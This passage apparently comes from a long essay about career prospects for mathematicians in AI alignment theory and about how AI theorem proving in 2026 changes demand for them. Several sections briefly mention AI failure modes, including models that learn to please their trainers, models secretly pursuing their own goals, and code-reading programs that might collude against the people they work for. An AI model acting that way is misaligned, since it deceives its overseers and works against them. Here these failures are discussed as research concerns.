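Three hypothetical examples show how much a theorist's choices depend on their subject. The first is a category theorist whose ARIA contract runs until autumn 2027. One of ARIA's cybersecurity teams might want help specifying programs, but those projects also have to finish by the end of November 2027, so joining one would mean new work without any extra time.

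Some employers want people who can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In November Resolution had an opening in Berkeley for a Lean engineer. *Lean + AI Safety at the Beneficial AI Foundation* (Singh, 2025) advertised formal verification work in May 2025 at the foundation, a nonprofit that works on provably safe AI. The work could be done remotely, in the Bay Area, or near MIT. Many category theorists who study programming languages already know Lean or could learn it quickly, but they would be taking an engineering job and might never use most of what they had worked out for ARIA.

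The theorist could also propose a new research area to Resolution, whose list of areas is open, but would have to explain what a mathematics of composition has to do with training neural networks. A reasonable answer is that nobody can prove much about a large network all at once, so theorems that build a guarantee for the whole from guarantees for the parts would help. ARC already makes its estimates one layer at a time, but they are approximate, and small errors accumulate. If each of eight layers inflated the estimate by 5 per cent, the final answer would be too high by 1.05^8 − 1, or about 48 per cent. Controlling such errors takes probability theory, which many category theorists haven't used since they were students.

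So this theorist lacks an employer that wants the category theory itself and can pay for it after 2027. The most likely candidate is a university computer science department, which probably wouldn't care whether the research was about alignment.

### A new PhD in complexity theory

A complexity theorist has much better prospects, because the central result about debate is already stated in terms they use. Suppose two AI systems disagree about the outcome of a computation with 1,048,576 steps, and the computer's memory is small enough to write out in full. The first system writes down what the memory held halfway through, and the second says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with the chosen half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it. In general, a judge with little time can use two perfect debaters to settle any question that a computer could answer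 with a modest amount of memory, even if the computer would take exponentially long.

A recent graduate with a doctorate on related problems could apply to work on debate at Resolution, spend ten weeks at ARC, or look for a postdoctoral position funded by an Alignment Project grant. Victor Lecomte joined ARC after such a doctorate. According to the EA Opportunities Board, ARC can also sponsor American work visas that are exempt from the annual limit.

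Complexity theorists may even be able to move between these employers. Resolution's founders point out that ARC's kind of research keeps producing conjectures in complexity theory, which researchers in other parts of the field may be able to settle. A theorist who spent two years on debate would therefore be useful to ARC, as a former ARC researcher would be to Resolution. Of the three theorists, the complexity theorist is the most likely to have two offers at once.

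New graduates may have difficulty finding a suitable post for their first two years. Resolution wants people who can work independently, and a new graduate may not be ready. ARC supervises closely but has very few places. A postdoctoral post lasts longer, but the professor may also be new to alignment and unable to say which theorems would matter. The field lacks supervised posts of two or three years in groups that already know the subject. Without one, the graduate's best plan is probably to take the postdoctoral post and visit ARC during it.

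### A tenured analyst

The third theorist is a professor of analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits, integrals and approximation. Much of singular learning theory would look familiar. When a model's error is w² or w⁴, as in the earlier example, how strongly an idealised learner with n pieces of training data favours the solution depends on the integral

∫ e^(−nw²) dw or ∫ e^(−nw⁴) dw.

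Replacing w with u/n^(1/2) in the first integral and u/n^(1/4) in the second shows that they are proportional to n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/4). If the learner gets 10,000 times as much data, the first integral becomes 100 times smaller but the second only 10 times smaller, so the learner increasingly favours the second solution. The exponents 1/2 and 1/4 are the local learning coefficients. Any analyst could easily do this calculation, but doing it for a real network is much harder.

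ARC's work on random networks would suit an analyst too, since much of it consists of proving which small quantities one can ignore. ARC is open to part-time work and to visits of one to three months, so the professor could try it during a sabbatical. Resolution would pay more but would probably want the professor to move to Berkeley. Murfet gave up tenure for this field and now helps to run its largest theory organisation, but someone who gave up tenure in 2027 would join as an employee and couldn't count on getting another permanent university job.

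Researchers may do better to stay in their current jobs. In *AI Safety for Mathematicians*, an essay written with help from two AI models, alkjash advises senior researchers to contact organisations directly. alkjash also thinks mathematicians may soon get money for AI safety more easily from philanthropists than from the National Science Foundation, the American public funder of basic research. The essay doesn't name a fund that is open to such proposals now. The Alignment Project would have been ideal, but it is unlikely to have another funding round this year.

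A professor of mathematical analysis with a grant could hire two postdoctoral researchers and check their proofs from the start. That would help with the shortage of supervisors, but not immediately, because the professor would first have to learn which questions in alignment are worth a proof. A paid year to do that, with the university job kept open, would be more useful to the professor than most of the jobs on offer, but nobody seems to be advertising one.

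### Entry and movement compared

The evidence on whether newcomers can get in is mixed, but more encouraging than in 2023. Lecomte and Robinson joined ARC almost straight from doctorates in pure theory, Iliad has added places as demand grew, and the university posts are open to people who have never worked on alignment. But employers can't supervise many beginners, and at least one team may have stopped reading applications. A good mathematician with a doctorate who can work alone has a fair chance of getting in. Someone who still needs guidance can get a few months of training, but will probably have to return to a university for the rest.

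There is less sign of theorists moving between employers than of newcomers getting in. Several employers can use complexity theory and probability, and Wu's career suggests that they will hire people trained in a different approach. But there are very few examples of theorists moving on their own between established employers, and none from the largest group of ARIA's grant-holders. Complexity theorists may be entering a small labour market, but category theorists are still in a niche that depends on one funder.

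## Whether AI that proves theorems raises or lowers the demand for theorists

In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed for decades to prove. Alignment theorists are also paid to prove theorems, so their employers may soon need fewer theorists. But if AI makes theorems easier to prove, theory could become a much more useful way to study AI, and somebody would still have to decide what to prove.

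### The results of 2026

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. Each cost less than $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for a released model, according to Willison (2026). Three solved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are dramatically changing how people do mathematical research.

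In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, selected from attempts at about 4,000 problems. It withdrew three the next day and revised 14. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 traced all three withdrawals to one sign error (*1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”*, 2026). The model had used +1 where the paper's convention required −1, and two other manuscripts relied on the same construction. About 42 per cent of the main results came with material in Lean, so a computer could check at least part of the reasoning.

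Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Konstantin Kakaes wrote in Quanta Magazine about the contrast between the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

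The cheap results probably matter more to alignment theorists than the famous one. If a theorist can state a question precisely, AI now has a fair chance of answering it for the price of a laptop.

### Proofs as a filter

Resolution's founders think AI that proves theorems makes theory a better investment. They want AI systems to do large amounts of alignment research, and their main difficulty is telling real progress from work that only looks good. Experiments and proofs catch different bad ideas, so a group that uses both can let AI systems work on more ideas at once with less supervision. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds.

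Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 ideas for making models safer, of which ten work. All ten pass an experiment, but so do a tenth of the 990 bad ideas. That leaves 109 ideas, of which about 9 per cent work. Suppose researchers also require a proof that each idea works in a simplified model of training. If the good ideas and a tenth of the remaining bad ones pass this second test, about ten bad ideas are left, so about half of the remaining ideas work.

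The improvement depends on the two tests being wrong in different cases. If the experiment and the simplified model share a false assumption, half of the 99 bad ideas might also pass the second test, and only about 17 per cent of the ideas that passed both tests would work.

The timing of AI progress may also make theorists more valuable. AI seems to be getting better at mathematics faster than at AI research as a whole. If that continues, there may be a period when AI can prove a great deal about safety but can't yet design much stronger successors. Computing power used for safety mathematics during that period could be far more useful than the same amount used later, but hardly anyone is ready to use it this way. On this view, both theory and the people who could direct it are undervalued.

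The objection that theory has contributed little to modern AI, which companies have mostly improved by trying things and keeping what worked, is weaker when applied to safety. A company can recover from a hundred failed attempts to make a model more capable, but it might not recover from deploying one dangerous superintelligence, so it has more reason to want an argument that a system is safe before deploying it.

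A better objection is that AI can automate experiments too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI researchers on ten known alignment failures and compared them with 28 experienced people. The AI researchers could reduce failures of this kind. But public benchmarks or automated audits could measure all ten, and the results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to judge. So a precise target helps automation, whether it is a theorem or a test score. Theory has an advantage only where it can supply precise targets that experimenters don't have.

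### Choosing what to prove

Very few worries about AI start out as precise questions. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), Lionel Levine, the mathematician who put the AI-generated open problems online, gives a hypothetical example of what can go wrong. An AI tool for proving inequalities returns a correct, machine-checked proof, but of a weaker statement than the mathematician using it wanted. The checker cannot detect the mistake because the mistake is in the definition of the task.

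The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that volunteers confirmed: that the formal statement was correct, that the files compiled, that they proved that exact statement, and that the proof was valid. Software could do nearly all the work on the last three. The first needed experts in number theory, but they had already checked the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. This made the proof unusually easy to check, and the volunteers could certify its 17 million lines in a day. Alignment has no such library of agreed statements. If an AI system produced 17 million lines of Lean tomorrow as a proof that a training method is safe, theorists could spend years arguing about whether the formal statement captured what "safe" means.

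AI has helped to correct and prove at least one theorem in alignment. The theorem concerns two programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each program can read the other's code before it moves. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can find a proof, using the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, each seems to need the other to cooperate first.

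A group that included Paul Christiano proved some years ago that the two FairBots do cooperate. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. The axioms of arithmetic can prove this fact about the programs. Löb's theorem says that whenever the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", they also prove φ. So a proof of φ exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

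A real program can't search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch published a version in which FairBot considers only proofs up to length k, and two copies cooperate once k is large enough. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's proof while auditing Levine's open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions on 28 July. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version in Lean, and their software writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

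This is good evidence that AI can do part of a theorist's job, including a part that human reviewers had done badly. However, the Lean version uses a specially designed system of proof, and nobody yet knows how large k must be in a standard one. Somebody also has to decide what the theorem means for safety. Levine points out that programs that can read each other's code might cooperate in ways that help people or collude against the people they work for, and the same proof covers both cases. It's also unclear how far a theorem about short programs applies to neural networks, which are much harder to prove things about.

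Some of Levine's problems leave the definition open on purpose. One is about the local learning coefficient, which measures how many nearby settings of a model are almost as good as the current one. Simple networks often learn in steps, pausing at places where the error is nearly flat but can still fall in some direction. The usual definition doesn't work there, because some nearby settings are better than the current one. Levine asks for a new definition and a proof about it, and suggests one that counts only the settings whose error is within a small distance ε of the current error. An AI could calculate the consequences of many candidate definitions, but a theorist would still have to say which one measures what people care about.

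However, AI now also helps choose the problems. Levine supplied the idea and structure of the survey, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of problems in one night, and Sol then checked whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. This produced a large research programme with little human labour, but nobody knows yet how many of the problems are worth solving.

### Fewer people to do the proving

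David Africa, then at UK AISI, argued in March 2026 that alignment research was short of good questions, not of people to carry out the work. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divides the work into four kinds. The easiest to automate is well-specified work, such as proving a lemma when the strategy is clear. Finding a new proof strategy is harder, and turning a vague concern into a precise question is harder still. Africa expected that deciding which research directions matter would be automated last.

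He thought AI would do nearly all of the first kind for most alignment work within 6 to 12 months, and concluded that funders should stop paying for it and instead pay for senior people with good judgement and the tools to support them. He wrote that three of his team's five research agendas still lacked the right precise questions. He expected AI to make that work perhaps twice as fast, and didn't expect a larger change for 18 months.

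One of Africa's forecasts already looks wrong. He tentatively expected the automation of well-defined theory to lag 6 to 12 months behind that of experiments, keeping human theorists essential for longer than experimenters. Five months later, OpenAI was solving decade-old problems for under $2,000 each. Those problems were already precise, so the results don't weaken his main argument and if anything strengthen it, because proving became cheap sooner than he expected while choosing the question apparently did not.

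Africa's argument implies more demand for a few theorists and less for the rest. He writes that the returns to funding "the right mathematicians" will rise a lot. He also says Google DeepMind was having trouble filling theory research posts, which suggests that even a rich employer may not be able to find the people it wants.

The total number of jobs depends on how much funders' demand for theory grows as it gets cheaper. Suppose a theorist now spends 70 per cent of a project on proofs and 30 per cent on choosing definitions and judging results. If AI takes over the proofs and doubles the speed of everything else, the project needs 15 per cent as much of the theorist's time. Funders would have to want nearly seven times as many projects to employ the same number of theorists. That is conceivable given how quickly funding for alignment theory has grown, but much of the new money will pay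 for computing.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to keep more people than this calculation suggests. The paper calls a task crisp if experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, and gives proving a theorem as an example. Deciding what a theorem implies about a real AI system is a fuzzy task. Human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, so training an AI system to satisfy human reviewers teaches it to make the mistakes they don't notice. AI systems may also make mistakes unlike any a person would make, or use arguments that people can't follow.

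They worry most about combining evidence from many studies. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, and that each would look reassuring 20 per cent of the time even if it were. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would be misleading is 0.2^10, or about one in 10 million. If all ten rest on the same false assumption, the chance could be nearly 20 per cent. Studies by copies of one AI model are more likely to share an assumption than studies by ten people. The sign error that invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts is a small example. Someone found that error within a day, but a mistake in alignment research could go unnoticed until a dangerous model is already in use.

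Two of the four people who wrote this warning, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, co-founded Resolution a month later, so they evidently don't think the danger makes automation hopeless. But if they are right about it, an employer that automates its proofs should hire more people to examine what the proofs assume, preferably people who trained in different places and don't all share the same beliefs. That would be a reason to keep several independent theory groups even if one of them could write all the proofs.

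The effect on beginners is more worrying. Resolution's founders say that researchers acquire judgement through long experience and intensive mentorship, and much of that experience has traditionally been proving other people's lemmas. If nobody pays people to prove lemmas, fewer will get the practice. Resolution also hopes to record how its experts make research decisions, so that models can learn to make them too. A senior theorist who joins may therefore help automate the part of the job that is now hardest to automate.

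### What the money is buying

ARC and Resolution now recruit people to help automate research as well as to prove theorems, though this change is hard to separate from the general growth in hiring. Resolution's founders warn that much of the automation work will be mundane, such as writing instructions for coding agents and building tools that let one company's model check another's. They expect people and machines to build a large body of work together, rather than a model working through a list of problems on its own.

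ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* assigns theorists the question of how to expand the kinds of system that people can formally model and specify. Finding the proofs is increasingly a job for AI agents. Africa recommends the same division of labour. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, goes further. In it, a researcher offers to write formal statements by hand from an AI system's informal account of its results, then ask AI systems for the proofs. The researcher might also test how well people can spot a deliberately misleading formal statement.

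Employers would have a financial reason to reorganise. In October, about 4,000 attempts gave OpenAI 722 manuscripts, or roughly one for every five and a half problems. If each attempt costs $2,000 whether or not it succeeds, a finished result costs about $11,000. Resolution's level 4 salary of $346,000 would then buy around 31 results, and its $108m base grant would buy nearly 10,000. The real figures could be quite different, since OpenAI hasn't said what its failures in August cost and it used a different model in October. But even at ten times the price, Resolution could afford about 1,000 answers, and there are far fewer than 1,000 precise questions whose answers would clearly make AI safer. An organisation in that position would gain little from another prover and much more from someone who can find ten good questions.

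That calculation also assumes theorists can use the best models. OpenAI got its August and October results from models it hadn't released. Resolution's founders expect that AI companies may keep their strongest models to themselves for long periods and refuse to share them with outside groups that lack good security. They give this as one reason to build a large organisation. A professor with two postdoctoral researchers, or an institute of five people, may have to work with older models, and a theorist who wants the newest ones may have to join an AI company. Automation could therefore move theory jobs towards the biggest employers even if the total number of jobs stays the same.

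### Mathematicians looking for a new purpose

The same results have unsettled mathematicians, some of whom might now consider alignment. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about the AI companies. The text appears in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argue that mathematicians solve famous problems to reach understanding, and that companies which mass-produce solutions are pursuing them at the expense of that understanding. They also say that rushed solutions often fail to credit earlier work.

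An alignment researcher would recognise the first complaint, because a model that learns to please its trainers instead of doing what they want has the same fault. The medallists also link their problem to wider ones that affect all of society. But their "misalignment" is mainly between companies and a profession. They don't ask mathematicians to work on AI safety, and someone who agrees with them completely could reasonably decide to have nothing more to do with AI.

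In *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, Hofer (2026) opposes withdrawal, which he thinks is already fashionable among mathematicians. He fears that governments and companies will set the goals and call in mathematicians afterwards to check results and maintain databases. Alignment theorists could end up in the same position, certifying proofs about definitions that an AI company chose. The work would be paid, but it wouldn't use the judgement that Africa and the founders of Resolution consider most valuable.

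Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October to discuss how to respond to AI. Their recommendations would make it easier for mathematicians to move into alignment. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments stop treating theorems as the main measure of achievement and give credit for new questions, formalisation and clear exposition. It calls for universities, companies and governments to form partnerships whose aims include advancing AI safety. It also recommends flexible leave and joint posts, which are close to what a tenured professor would need to spend a year learning about alignment. The participants were uncertain enough about the future to suggest that departments might, for now, accept research statements that leave out future plans.

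These recommendations came with no money. If departments follow them, a young mathematician could spend two years on definitions for alignment and return to a university without having wasted the time. That would make short alignment posts much less risky to take, even if it didn't create more of them.

Most of the new money for mathematicians is for work other than alignment research. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15m effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI pledged $5m after a backlash from mathematicians (Euronews, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation*, 2026). Anthropic's $5m includes computing and access to Claude as well as cash. The effort pays for workshops and conferences, and is meant to help mathematicians check, understand and extend what AI produces.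 The foundation also invited bids by 1 December for institutes devoted to mathematics and AI (Simons Foundation, *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes*, 2026). A workshop won't draw anyone away from a salaried job at Resolution, but a new institute might, and people who worked there could keep calling themselves mathematicians.

There is plenty of checking and explaining to do. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, began a readable account of the Riemann proof within a day of its release. By 22 November his draft ran to 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to 13 further statements, none of which it proved outright (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Many mathematicians would enjoy this work more than alignment, and it's closer to what they know. This kind of work may not last, though, since Rubinstein wrote the draft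 with help from three companies' AI systems.

AI companies are the stronger competitors for mathematicians, and have already hired Alpöge and Jacob Tsimerman. Start-ups such as Axiom Math also want people who can help AI do mathematics. Nobody seems to have counted how many mathematicians have taken such jobs. The companies can offer high pay, the newest models and a part in the most exciting results. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes conversations that persuaded about 20 colleagues and students that AI has more than a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Those conversations depended on personal trust, and the piece describes repeating them with ten times as many people as demanding and risky.

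Some mathematicians argue that their skills suit safety research. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Xiaoyu He, who thinks many unsolved safety problems are "substantively mathematical" and that people keep forgetting the story of Tsimerman's move. He also observes that mathematicians tend to cope with heavy subjects by focusing on enticing little puzzles. Levine's list of open problems could put that habit to good use, or it could let people feel they are helping while avoiding the harder question of which puzzles matter.

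So more mathematicians are likely to apply, but many of them will offer skill at proving theorems, which has lost the most value. A mathematician known for difficult proofs may have less to offer an alignment group in 2027 than one known for good definitions. Existing measures of achievement, as the Harvard group says, mostly reward difficult proofs.

### Evidence to look for by the end of 2028

Africa's 18 months end in September 2027. By then it should be clearer whether AI can choose definitions and not only work out their consequences. The debate theorem is a fair test because it still needs a weaker stability condition. If an AI system proposes one without much guidance, and complexity theorists outside the company that built the system adopt the condition in their own work, the argument that people must choose the definitions will be much weaker. Correct proofs about conditions that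 nobody uses would not weaken that argument, even if there were many of them.

Hiring will provide other evidence. If Resolution has become much more productive by mid-2028 and still wants more theorists, easier proofs have probably raised demand. If it has many more engineers, a far larger computing bill and the same dozen or so theorists, they have probably narrowed it. Salaries would help to distinguish the two cases, since the gap between senior and junior theorists' pay should grow if judgement is scarce and proving is easy.

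Most of the two-year university posts funded by the Alignment Project will end in 2028. The people leaving them will have a few years' experience in alignment but perhaps no reputation for choosing problems well. Ordinary theorists will still be in demand if employers compete to hire them. But if Resolution and ARC hire only people who already lead research, and universities stop advertising posts for newcomers, AI will have taken over the work that theorists used to do to become senior.
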